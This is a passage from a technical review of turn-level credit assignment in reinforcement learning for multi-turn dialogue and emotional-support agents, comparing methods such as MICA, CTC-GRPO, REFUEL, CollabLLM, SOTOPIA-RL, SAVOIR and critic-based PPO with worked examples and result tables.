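A substitute that takes less compute is to compare replies that have the same turn number. *MTDrive* (2026) does this for a driving task by normalising each turn's reward across all attempts at that turn. A poor first turn then gets no credit for a good second turn. But a first turn that made the good second turn possible gets no credit for that either, because only its own reward counts.

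MICA uses the return from each turn as well as the turn's own reward. It runs several conversations from one scenario and computes each reply's advantage as an equal mix of two comparisons:

A = ½ · (return from turn t − mean return at turn t) / (spread of returns at turn t)

  + ½ · (reward at turn t − mean reward over all turns) / (spread of rewards over all turns)

The first half compares a reply's return only with returns from the same turn number in the other conversations. The second compares the reply's immediate reward with those of every reply in the group, whatever their turn. Zhang and colleagues treat the two differently because returns in their training data changed steadily over a conversation, as one would expect when fewer rewards remain to be added up. Immediate rewards showed no such trend, so pooling them was safe and gave a larger sample.

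Replies at the same turn number can start from different states, however, which makes their returns hard to compare when rewards are based on state changes. Suppose two conversations both start at a distance of 10. In the first, an excellent opening brings the user to 2, and the next reply brings them to 0. In the second, a poor opening leaves the user at 8, and the next reply brings them to 0. Ignoring the discount, the second replies have returns of 2 and 8. Subtracting their mean of 5 gives −3 and +3, before the algorithm divides by the spread. The reply with −3 also covered all the remaining distance, and its return is lower only because the better opening had left less to cover.

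Leaving the division aside, this is noise rather than a consistent bias, because any reply at that point in the first conversation would have had just as little left to gain. But as with GRPO's shared score, the noise averages out only over many replies from the same point, which training rarely provides.

Small groups make the comparison even cruder. Zhang and colleagues use four conversations per scenario, which end at different times. If two are still running at turn 12, dividing by the spread gives one reply +1 and the other −1, whether their returns were far apart or almost equal. If only one is still running, the first half of its advantage is 0, and only the immediate reward counts.

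Mixing in the immediate reward reduces the noise, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the mixture never varies more than either half. They chose equal weights after trying others. But the mixture shifts credit towards quick results, because the immediate reward counts in both halves while later rewards count in only one.

MICA credits replies for delayed benefits, but much less than its discount of 0.95 suggests. As a rough calculation, suppose ten rewards remain, all independent and equally variable. Their discounted sum has about 2.6 times the spread of a single reward, so dividing by that spread shrinks each reward's contribution to the first half of the score. An immediate gain then counts nearly four times as much as an equal gain one turn later, whereas in the discounted sum itself the ratio is 1 to 0.95.

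### How MICA performs

Zhang and colleagues trained four models on 727 scenarios, limiting conversations to 15 turns for the two smaller models and 30 for the larger ones. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, played the user and judged the replies during training. They tested the models on EMPA's 30 private cases, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the user and judges. The agent has up to 45 turns and fails early if the user's state gets worse five turns in a row. Training and testing therefore used different models to play the user but measured empathy the same way.

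The comparison is unusually informative because every method had the same per-turn rewards. GRPO and one version of REINFORCE++ summed them into a single score for the conversation. A second version of REINFORCE++ used each turn's immediate reward, normalised over the whole training batch. The table gives average EMPA scores over three training runs.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | REINFORCE++, one score per conversation | REINFORCE++, immediate rewards | MICA |
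|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Within REINFORCE++, replacing one score per conversation with separate rewards per turn added 18.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and between 3.3 and 5.6 for the other models. MICA's further gain varied less, from 4.6 to 7.9 points. The headline result, that MICA scores more than twice as high as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, is therefore not typical.

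Immediate rewards did surprisingly well by themselves, since they give a reply no credit for anything that happens later. One explanation is that the noise from sharing a single score across replies did more harm than ignoring later effects. Another is that EMPA's judge usually recognises a helpful reply straight away, so there is little delayed benefit to miss. We can't tell from the scores which is right. If the second is, the advantage of immediate rewards may disappear in conversations where the best replies take longer to help.

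Zhang and colleagues also trained two of the models on each half of MICA's formula separately.

| Model | Immediate rewards only | Returns only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 36.1 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 54.5 | 58.2 |

Neither half is better for both models, but the combination beats the better half by three to four points on each. The immediate half alone scores only slightly higher than REINFORCE++ on immediate rewards, by 1.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of MICA's lead over that method must therefore come from adding the returns rather than from normalising within each scenario. This is the best evidence in these experiments that crediting replies for their later effects helps in emotional support.

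The gains are modest in absolute terms because the test has only 30 cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, MICA passed an average of 8.7 cases over three training runs, compared with 6.7 for the better of its two halves alone. Repeating the training captures variation between runs, but not how much the result depends on those particular 30 cases. On two other tests of emotional intelligence, MICA scored 1.3 to 4.2 points higher than the untrained models.

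Changing the judge made little difference. Each model's final EMPA scores differed by at most 2.7 points whether Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 or GLM-4.7 judged the training conversations. The judges gave rewards of different sizes, but MICA mostly cancels such differences by subtracting averages and dividing by spreads. The judges also broadly agreed on which kinds of empathy a reply showed. When they scored the same replies, the similarity between their score vectors was at least 0.78, where 1 means an identical direction.

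This rules out dependence on one judge's quirks, but not on biases that all the judges share. If they all scored validation too highly, swapping one for another wouldn't reveal it. The researchers also used the same simulated user throughout.

MICA needs no extra conversations and no critic, but the judge has to rate every reply. For the two smaller models, this took about 30 minutes per training step on eight high-end graphics processors, and with GLM-4.7 it took about 50 minutes on sixteen. Zhang and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its reliance on such detailed feedback, which is often hard to obtain outside a simulator.

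### Comparing a reply with the rest of its conversation

CTC-GRPO avoids comparing individual turns across conversations. It starts with the ordinary GRPO advantage, which every reply in a conversation shares, and then adjusts it according to how each reply did relative to the others in the same conversation:

A_t = shared advantage + 15 · (process reward at turn t − mean process reward in this conversation)

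The subtraction inside the brackets is the *centring* in Centered Turn-Credit GRPO. The process rewards add up to the total change in the user's state, so their mean is the average improvement per reply. A reply gets extra credit if its improvement is above that average and loses credit if it is below.

Suppose a conversation has a shared advantage of +0.8 and three replies with process rewards of 0.07, −0.03 and 0.05. The mean reward is 0.03, so the replies differ from it by +0.04, −0.06 and +0.02. Multiplying these differences by 15 and adding the shared advantage gives +1.4, −0.1 and +1.1. Training then makes the second reply slightly less likely, even though the conversation went well. The three advantages still average +0.8, so subtracting the mean moves credit between replies without changing how the conversation compares with the others in its group.

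Without centring, the advantages would be +1.85, +0.35 and +1.55. Each is 0.45 higher than with centring, so training would reinforce even the reply that set the user back. Zhu and colleagues point out that the added amount acts as an extra reward for the whole conversation, on top of an outcome advantage that GRPO has already normalised. No group average offsets it, so once most conversations go reasonably well, it raises the advantage of nearly every reply. It also favours short conversations, because the same total improvement gives a higher mean over four turns than over eight.

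The weight is as large as 15 mainly to correct for scale, since shared advantages are around 1 and differences in process reward are around 0.01. Zhu and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 20 and got the best average scores between 10 and 15. The formula for simulated sales calls from Li, Chang and colleagues can be rearranged into the same form, but its weight is one divided by the spread of conversation scores. That weight becomes very large when all the conversations in a group score about the same. CTC-GRPO keeps its weight constant and also sets a minimum for the spread it divides by.

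Centring preserves the average over replies but not the average over tokens. The training loss is computed token by token, so if the best reply in a conversation is also the longest, its extra credit has more effect than the matching penalties on shorter replies. A model could therefore learn to write longer replies in its more successful turns, though Zhu and colleagues don't report whether theirs did.

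A more important limitation is that the adjustment counts only immediate effects. If a question changes nothing at first but lets a later reply succeed, the later reply raises the conversation's mean, and the question falls further below it. In an eight-turn conversation, a later gain of 0.1 takes about 0.19 off the turn credit of every other reply, including the one that made it possible. The shared advantage also rises, usually by more, so the question still gets more total credit in a conversation that ends well. But the shared advantage is the same credit that GRPO gives every reply, including filler, so CTC-GRPO is more precise than GRPO only for immediate effects.

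### How CTC-GRPO performs

EIBench has 213 test scenarios of four kinds: comforting a user after a bad event, holding a boundary under pressure, repairing trust after the agent's own mistake, and building rapport with a stranger. The test scenarios come from situations that people wrote or collected. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the training scenarios from lists of themes and relationships, then checked each one against the most similar test scenarios and rewrote any duplicates. Qwen3-Max plays the user in training and in the main test. Average scores run from −100 to +100, and 0 means the user ended up where they started.

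| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average EIBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | −22.4 |
| CTC-GRPO without the process reward | −4.9 |
| CTC-GRPO without centring | +10.0 |
| Full CTC-GRPO | +22.4 |

Without the process reward, CTC-GRPO is ordinary GRPO on the outcome reward, apart from the minimum spread. This version improved the model by 17.5 points, but users on average still ended up slightly worse off than they began. Adding the process reward without centring gained another 14.9 points, and centring it gained 12.4 more, so centring helped almost as much as adding the reward. The uncentred version improved at first but began to decline soon after its average reward turned positive, as one would expect if the extra push caused the decline. These are single scores with no measure of variation between runs, but the gaps are large.

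The process reward has an advantage in this test because it consists of the steps the simulator takes to reach the final score. The experiment shows that training on those steps helps a model raise the simulator's score, but not that the steps match how a person would have felt after each reply. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the per-turn updates are noisy.

Testing with a second simulator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gives some idea of how much of the improvement was specific to Qwen3-Max, the simulator used in training. The 8-billion-parameter model kept most of its improvement, gaining 40.3 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (from −23.7 to +16.6) compared with 44.8 with Qwen3-Max. The 32-billion-parameter model kept only about half, gaining 13.1 points compared with 25.3. Both models also improved by about 12 points on SAGE, the support test that RLVER's simulated user comes from. The SAGE results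 compare the trained models with their starting points and not with plain GRPO, so they show that the training carried over but not how much of the benefit came from turn-level credit.

The evidence from people is less direct, because they rated the 15 existing models on the leaderboard and none of the CTC-GRPO models. Raters talked to pairs of anonymous models in the same scenarios and chose the one that handled the situation better, producing more than 4,000 judgements. Their ranking agreed less closely with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's (a correlation of 0.70) than with Qwen3-Max's.

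Some of the disagreement between people and simulators was about manner. Raters put two Gemini models first and second, while Qwen3-Max had placed them fourth and eighth. Zhu and colleagues suggest, based on sampled dialogues, that people liked how Gemini tended to put itself on the user's side, with phrases such as "let's figure this out together". If the simulators give such phrases too little weight, their turn-by-turn scores will give too little credit to the replies that contain them.

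## What does replaying a conversation from the same point add?

Most of the methods so far compare replies given in different situations, because rollouts diverge after the first turn. In a simulated conversation, the training program can save the state just before a reply, let the model answer and continue to the end, then return to the saved point and have the model try a different reply. Both replies go to the same user in the same mood, so nothing that happened earlier can explain why one conversation ended better.

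### Credit as a difference between two replies

Zhang defines credit in these terms. It is the expected difference in outcome between the reply the agent gave and a stated alternative, from the same state and with the same way of continuing:

credit of reply a = average of (R after a − R after a′)

Here R is the outcome and a′ is the alternative, which can be one particular reply or a reply sampled from a stated probability distribution. "The same way of continuing" covers the model that writes the later replies, the length of the conversation, the judge and the sources of randomness.

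Changing any of these changes the number. In the invented example, the challenge is worth +1 compared with comfort, but +0.5 compared with the model's usual even mixture of the two. The second figure is the advantage, the special case where the alternative is the model's normal behavior. The choice of which model continues the conversation matters at least as much, since a clarifying question is worth little if that model ignores the answer.

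Replay helps most with poor replies in good conversations, such as the change of subject that GRPO rewarded after the successful challenge. Replaying the conversation from that point with a follow-up instead immediately shows that changing the subject lowers the score by two points.

### Why a transcript may not settle even the sign

Zhang proves two results about when this contrast can be known. The first is that the average difference between paired outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the credit if both replies start from the same restored state and everything afterwards follows the same rules.

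The second result is that, without further assumptions, it may be impossible to tell whether a reply helped or hurt from logs that hold only the text, the reply and the outcome, however many logs there are. Zhang proves this by constructing two worlds that produce identical logs. In a counselling version of the proof, every caller writes the same first message, but only half are ready to be challenged. The counsellor can tell which callers are ready from something outside the transcript, such as an earlier call. The counsellor challenges the ready callers and comforts the others, and every conversation ends well, with a score of 1.

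| Caller | Reply given | Score | Score after the other reply, world 1 | Score after the other reply, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Challenge | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Not ready | Comfort | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, ready callers need the challenge and the others would do well either way, so challenging everyone would score half a point higher on average than comforting everyone. In world 2, ready callers would do well either way and a challenge would harm the others, so challenging everyone would score half a point lower. The logs never include the outcomes in the last two columns, so no analysis of the logs can tell the two worlds apart.

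Differences between users that the transcript doesn't show are a serious problem when learning from records of human counsellors, who often know about them and can reply accordingly. They are a less serious problem for a model in training, which chooses its reply using only the transcript and chance. Two users with the same transcript are then equally likely to be challenged, whatever they are hiding, so it is fair to compare the outcomes of users who were challenged with those of users who weren't. This is also why GRPO's shared score can be right on average without replay. In practice, the same transcript almost never occurs twice, but replay lets the developer repeat it as often as the budget allows.

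### Restoring a simulated user

To replay a conversation from the same point, the program has to restore everything that affects what the user does next, which may include more than the visible messages. The simulated users in RLVER and EIBench, for instance, also have hidden scores for how they feel. If the program restores only the messages, the simulator has to work out those scores again. It might put the user's mood at 40 before one reply and at 60 before the other, and the 20-point gap would look like an effect of the replies. The program therefore has to save the persona, the scores and any private reasoning along with the messages.

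Zhang distinguishes between feeding text back into a model, resuming the exact internal state of its text generation, and restoring an outside environment, such as a half-filled shopping basket. As a check, Zhang suggests replaying the *same* reply several times from the same saved point to see how much the outcomes vary. The continuations don't need to share random draws. Sharing them can reduce noise but doesn't change the average being estimated.

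A conversation with a real person can't be replayed from the same point, because the person remembers the first reply. The nearest substitute is an experiment that gives different people different replies at random at a chosen point. This can show which reply works better on average for people in that situation, but not which would have worked better for any one of them. Replay in a simulator can measure credit for an individual conversation, but the result holds only for the simulated user.

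### REFUEL: two endings from one random turn

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, built a training method called REFUEL around a single rewind per conversation. It works as follows:

1. Take an opening prompt from a dataset, then randomly choose a conversation length of one to five turns and one turn within it.
2. Let the current model talk with a simulated user until the end.
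3. Return to the chosen turn, sample a second reply there, and play out the rest again.
4. Score both finished conversations with an existing reward model.
5. Adjust the model so that its relative preference for the two replies shifts in line with the difference in score.

The last step fits this relation by least squares, where s is the conversation up to the chosen turn:

(1/η) · [ln(π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)) − ln(π_new(a′ | s) / π_old(a′ | s))] ≈ R − R′

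The number η controls how far the model moves from the old policy. The formula is derived from the policy that earns the highest expected return while staying close to the old one. That policy multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(ηQ) and rescales the results so they add up to one. The rescaling factor would be hard to compute, but it is the same for both replies, so it cancels when one reply's change in log-probability is subtracted from the other's.

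Q is unknown, so REFUEL estimates it from the score of one finished conversation, which is noisy but correct on average. In the invented example, a challenge scores 5 or 6 points higher than comfort half the time and 3 or 4 points lower the other half. The squared error is smallest at the average of these differences, which is the correct +1. With η = 0.2, a model that started with even odds and fit this average would challenge about 55% of the time. REFUEL needs no critic, but the averaging works only if the model generalizes across similar conversations, since each one supplies a single pair.

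Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions and reasoning tasks, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulating the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's replies with the untrained model's on 500 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won. The two middle rows are for versions of REFUEL that keep its regression but leave out another part.

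| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Trained on the last turn only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Trained on any turn, with earlier turns from a dataset | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not trained further | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

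REFUEL does best in the later turns, as a method that credits replies for how conversations end should. However, the differences are small relative to the standard error, which is about two points on each figure with 500 comparisons. The paper's headline claim that the small model outperforms the 70-billion-parameter one in long conversations holds at turns 4 and 5, but the larger model is well ahead in earlier turns and on average.

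The third row shows that replay alone isn't enough. That version also finishes two conversations from a shared point, but the point comes from a dataset instead of the model's own conversations, so the model learns what to do in situations its own replies may not lead to. Gao and colleagues left out PPO because of the computing it requires, so the experiment doesn't show how REFUEL compares with a trained critic.

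### Simulating what each candidate reply leads to

Later methods kept the rewind but used it to score each candidate reply. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for writing, coding and maths. For each candidate, they simulated three continuations of up to two further turns and averaged the scores. The score combined task success, a penalty for length and a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a hidden goal, such as a finished article, and was told to be vague about it at first.

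In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The assistant can write the code immediately, based on several assumptions that turn out to be wrong, or ask what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the first reply, and a test of the code gives both replies zero because the first is wrong and the second contains no code. When the simulation continues until the user has answered and the assistant has written the code, the question scores much higher.

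Wu and colleagues also tested this in training, on the document-writing task. They compared rewards that looked one, two or three turns ahead with several immediate rewards, one of which had the same components but no simulated future turns. Looking ahead generally produced better documents with less text to read, and two turns gave the best balance between benefit and computation. Because one of the immediate rewards had the same components, this is good evidence that the simulated turns themselves helped.

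The best trained version solved 16.5% of maths problems, while the original model solved 12.5% when prompted to ask questions. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it also asked too often when the question was clear, answering only 72% of those directly, down from 90%.

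Wu and colleagues argue that their reward captures causal effects, while earlier multi-turn methods, including REFUEL, learn only correlations. This overstates the difference from REFUEL, which also compares two replies from the same point. REFUEL then plays both conversations to the end, so it can capture later benefits that their two-turn window misses.

Some versions of CollabLLM use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes a preferred and a rejected reply and makes the first more likely relative to the second. DPO uses only which reply scored higher, not the margin, and the margin is what matters in the invented example. With one simulated future per reply, the challenge scores higher half the time and lower half the time, so DPO would learn no preference. Averaging three futures per reply barely helps, because the challenge still scores higher only half the time and ties in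 about 5% of cases. Wu and colleagues also trained a version with PPO, which does use the size of the reward.

#### Emotional support

Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, simulate one future for each candidate reply, stopping when a judge considers the user's problem resolved or the turns run out. The candidate's reward is:

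reward = ½ · (judge's final score + 1 / number of turns)

They then label each reply good or bad, depending on whether its reward passes a threshold, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far. During the main training, the classifier scores groups of replies to the same conversation, and GRPO compares the replies within each group. The compared replies therefore all start from the same point, and the compute-heavy simulation runs only once, before the main training.

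The second term in the reward favours short conversations. If the judge's final score is 1, a reply earns 0.75 when the problem is resolved in two turns and 0.67 when it takes three. The formula also halves the judge's score, so a question that adds a third turn has to raise that score by about 0.17 to make up for the lost reward. The difference disappears if both rewards fall on the same side of the threshold.

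With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method resolved 41.5% of test conversations, compared with 28.5% for the best competing method. Among other ways of using the simulated futures, DPO reached 31.5%, and a reward model trained to rank replies instead of classifying them reached 26.9%, about the same as the untrained model with the same prompt (26.5%). Performance evidently depends a great deal on how a method turns simulated futures into a reward. None of these versions used an immediate reward, so we can't tell from them how much looking ahead contributed.

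GPT-4o played both the user and the judge in testing. Three annotators with backgrounds in psychology also preferred the method's replies to those of every competing method, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether anyone's distress changed.

In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025) look three user messages ahead and base the reward on how often the user expresses the personal values that the agent set out to encourage, such as self-direction or benevolence, rather than on the user's mood. As an example of how mood can mislead, they report that a sentiment classifier rated a perfunctory "Thank you" as more positive (0.758) than a message in which the user committed to change but admitted it wouldn't be easy (0.583).

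At each turn, the simulation tries two replies, one with and one without a suggestion learned from Reddit support threads. If their rewards differ by more than two, the pair goes into DPO training. This stage lowered the user's estimated distress at the end of the conversation from 1.86 to 1.75 on a five-point scale, while a version that rewarded positive emotion ended at 1.86. The estimates come from a model whose ratings correlate at only 0.345 with those of real users, so gaps this small are weak evidence for either reward.

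### What replay costs

Branching four ways at every turn would take 65,536 conversations over eight turns and about 1.07 billion (4^15) over 15. It takes much less simulation to hold one 15-turn conversation and try four alternatives at each turn, without branching again inside those alternatives. This requires 60 continuations totaling 480 simulated turns, or 32 times the length of the original conversation. REFUEL needs even less simulation, with one extra continuation per conversation, but it provides information about only one turn.

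The larger burden is usually running enough continuations, because replay removes the noise from different histories but not the noise from what happens next. In the invented example, a challenge returns 8 or −1 and comfort returns 3 or 2, so their variances are 20.25 and 0.25. With n continuations of each, the standard error of the difference is √(20.5/n). The true difference of 1 equals two standard errors when n is 82.

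Doing this for two replies at every turn of a 15-turn conversation would take 2,460 continuations, or 19,680 simulated turns, as many as in 1,312 complete conversations. An uneven split would require fewer. Nearly all the noise comes from the challenge, so 90 continuations of the challenge and 10 of comfort give the same precision as 82 of each. A training program could adjust the split as it runs by giving more continuations to whichever reply has the more variable results. Challenges and questions are likely to need the most, since their benefit depends on how the user takes them and on what the agent does next.

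Individual comparisons don't have to be reliable on their own, because errors partly cancel over thousands of training conversations if the model generalizes from one conversation to the next. A critic also depends on this generalization. It predicts the outcome instead of simulating it, so it is the main substitute for replaying that uses less compute.

### Scoring replies after the conversation has ended

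Another way to avoid replaying conversations is to have a language model read the finished conversation and judge which replies mattered. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does this for role-played social situations, in which two characters with private goals negotiate, persuade or cooperate. GPT-4o gives each of the agent's replies a share between 0 and 1, and the reply's reward is that share times the conversation's final score for achieving the agent's goal. The shares don't have to add up to 1. The method computes similar rewards for building a relationship and for learning new information, and averages the three. A reward model is then trained to predict this average from the conversation up to that reply, and is used in GRPO on single replies.

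On 14 hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the other character, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.17 out of 10 for reaching its goal, while GPT-4o itself scored 6.97. Further tests used a weaker partner and started from a model that scored 6.76. The table gives the goal scores.

| How each reply got its reward | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Same final score for every reply | 5.61 |
| Final score for one selected reply, nothing for the rest | 6.64 |
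| Final score divided among the replies | 6.74 |
| Separate share for each reply | 7.21 |
| Separate shares, three dimensions | 7.81 |
| Separate shares, three dimensions, judged without seeing what came next | 6.69 |

In the last two rows, the same kind of judge produced a large improvement when it could read the whole conversation and none when it could read only the part before each reply. Seeing how the other character responded evidently helps a judge a great deal. Human raters also preferred the fully trained model to one from an earlier method, but the gap was 0.48 points, compared with 0.97 in GPT-4o's ratings.

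Still, the judge sees only what followed one reply and has to guess what would have followed another. In the invented example, conversations A and C open with the same challenge to the same user, so the challenge deserves the same credit in both. A judge that has seen the endings will probably rate it higher in A than in C, and multiplying by the final score widens the gap. Training the reward model partly evens this out, because the model sees the same opening with different labels and learns to predict their average. Training can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, such as crediting a warm closing message for a recovery that was already complete. Yu and colleagues found that labels from different language models correlated above 0.7, but those models could still share a bias, as could MICA's judges.

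*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judge's shares with *Shapley values*, a way of dividing a joint result among the members of a team, in this case the agent's replies. The method adds the replies to the conversation one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one improves the expected outcome. In the paper's illustration with three replies, the second reply improves the expected outcome by 1.2 in the two orders where it comes first, by 0.8 and 1.0 in the two where it comes between the others, and by 0.6 in the two where it comes last. Its Shapley value is the average over all six orders, 0.9.

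To estimate the value of a set of replies, the program deletes the agent's other replies from the transcript, along with the answers to them, and simulates two continuations from what remains. It samples up to 200 such sets per conversation and estimates the Shapley values by regression. Labeling one conversation can therefore take 400 simulated continuations. For a conversation with ten replies, the same number of continuations would allow 20 direct comparisons per reply from the true state.

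SAVOIR simulates future turns, but it starts from conversations that never happened. In the example of the user skipping a sister's wedding, the program might delete the challenge and the user's answer, "So it's my fault now." The agent's next message may then apologise for a remark that is no longer in the transcript. The result measures what a reply adds to an edited transcript, averaged over many edits, and not whether the reply was better than another the agent could have given.

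The method also rescales the values within each conversation so that the best reply gets 10 and the worst gets 0. In one example, raw values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3 become 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The worst reply therefore gets 0 whether the conversation as a whole went well or badly.

On the same 14 scenarios with GPT-4o as partner, SAVOIR scored 7.18. Feng and colleagues report this as a 7.5% gain over SOTOPIA-RL, which scored 6.68 when they retrained it on their own hardware. Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for the original SOTOPIA-RL, which would reduce the gain to 0.01 points. Five expert annotators preferred SAVOIR's division of credit in 67% of comparisons and SOTOPIA-RL's in 16%, so SAVOIR's division seems closer to what people consider fair.

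When the researchers also tested the method's two parts separately, simulated continuations alone scored 6.89 and Shapley values alone scored 6.96. The second result is hard to interpret. As described, that version gives every set of replies the original conversation's final score, so a Shapley calculation would divide the credit equally.

Zhang would allow such scores as training signals but not as measurements of causal credit, unless someone has checked them against replays. This check is practical in a simulator because it needs only a sample of replies. A developer could take a few dozen, replay each against an alternative enough times to get a clear difference, and see whether the judge's scores rank the replies in the same order as the replays do. The sample should include questions and challenges, since the scores could be accurate for ordinary comforting replies but not for these.

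## Can a learned value function tell where a conversation is heading?

A critic predicts the return instead of simulating it, and is usually a language model with one extra numerical output. If the critic is accurate, the algorithm can score a reply as soon as the user has answered it, by comparing the predictions before and after the reply.

### Passing a late result back to an early reply

This comparison is the *temporal-difference (TD) error*:

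δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

Here s_t is the dialogue before reply t, r_t is the reward for that reply, and s_(t+1) is the dialogue after the user responds. The error is positive if the reward plus the new prediction exceeds the old prediction.

In the invented example, the start is worth 3. After a challenge, the remaining rewards add up to 10 in conversation A and 1 in conversation C, so that state is worth their average, 5.5. After comfort, they add up to 1 or 0, so that state is worth 0.5. Without discounting, the credit is the immediate reward plus the next state's value, minus the start's value. The challenge gets −2 + 5.5 − 3 = +0.5, and comfort gets 2 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.5.

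| Conversation | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: challenge that works | +0.5 | +4.5 | 0 |
| B: comfort | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| C: challenge that fails | +0.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| D: comfort | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Both challenges get their true advantage regardless of what followed. The nine-point difference between A and C is attributed to the second reply. That is fair if the second reply in A was better, but if the difference came from the users, the reply gets credit or blame for luck.

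The calculation assumes that A and C look the same after the first turn. If the user's answer already showed how they had taken the challenge, the new state would be worth 10 in A and 1 in C, and the two openings would get +5 and −4. Their average would still be +0.5, but a critic removes only the noise that comes after the user's next message.

There are two main ways to train a critic. The simpler method, Monte Carlo, trains V to match the return that followed each state. Temporal-difference learning instead trains V(s_t) to match r_t + γ·V(s_(t+1)), so one prediction serves as part of the target for another. This is called *bootstrapping*, and it moves information back one turn at a time.

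Suppose every prediction in the example starts at zero and each round of training replaces it with its average target. At first, the openings are scored on immediate reward alone, with −2 for the challenge and +2 for comfort. The scores are +0.5 and +2.5 after one round, +2 and +1 after two, and the correct +0.5 and −0.5 after three. A bootstrapped critic therefore scores comfort higher until the late rewards reach its scores for the openings, which takes more rounds in longer conversations. The agent is usually learning from the critic during those rounds.

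### How far to rely on the predictions

Schulman and colleagues' *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) adds later TD errors to the first one, with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ_(t+2) + …

The number λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the score uses only the first TD error, so it depends heavily on the critic. At 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the score is the actual return minus the initial prediction. The table applies this to the challenge, again without discounting.

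| λ | Score in A | Score in C | Average | Underestimate that makes the average negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | more than 0.5 |
| 0.5 | +2.75 | −1.75 | +0.5 | more than 1 |
| 0.9 | +4.55 | −3.55 | +0.5 | more than 5 |
| 1 | +5 | −4 | +0.5 | none |

The last column is for a critic that underrates the state after a challenge and is right everywhere else. An underestimate of e lowers the challenge's average score by e(1 − λ). At λ = 0, an underestimate of more than 0.5 therefore makes a good challenge's average score negative, although the model would still come to prefer the challenge until the underestimate passed 1, because comfort scores −0.5. Raising λ reduces the effect of such errors but adds noise.

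This error is plausible because text from an upset user often precedes a bad ending. A critic that has learned this pattern will underrate the few conversations in which an upset user is about to feel better.

Unlike γ, λ doesn't change the objective. If the critic is exact, the estimate is correct on average at every λ. With λ = 0.9, a TD error ten turns later has a direct weight of only about 35%, and an early reply gets the rest of its credit for a late result through the critic's predictions.

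### One prediction per reply

PPO usually works token by token, so its critic makes a prediction at every token. *Turn-PPO* treats the whole reply as one action, so its critic makes one prediction, right before the reply. The paper argues that prediction is harder at the token level because the steps are uneven, with most adding a single token from the model and a few adding a whole block of text from outside.

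Working by turn rather than by token also makes it practical to set γ and λ below 1. A λ of 0.99 per token would shrink an effect 1,000 tokens away to 0.004% of its size. The researchers had to keep both at 1 for the token-level version, while the turn-level version did best with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9.

Their tests used WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where a wrong move can be irreversible. Neither involves dialogue. The table gives average rewards, which use different scales in the two tasks.

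| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Assigning credit by turn instead of by token made little difference in the shopping environment and much more in Sokoban. Using a critic mattered most where GRPO crashed. PPO also did best with one attempt at each of many shopping tasks, whereas GRPO needs several attempts at the same task. If that holds in dialogue, the same budget would cover more kinds of user, and the variety would help the critic generalize.

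### Learning values from old conversations

A critic can also learn from stored conversations, with no simulated user. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, introduced ILQL, which learns Q and V for every token of logged text. To generate a reply, ILQL starts with a model that imitates the logs, then raises the probability of tokens whose Q is above V.

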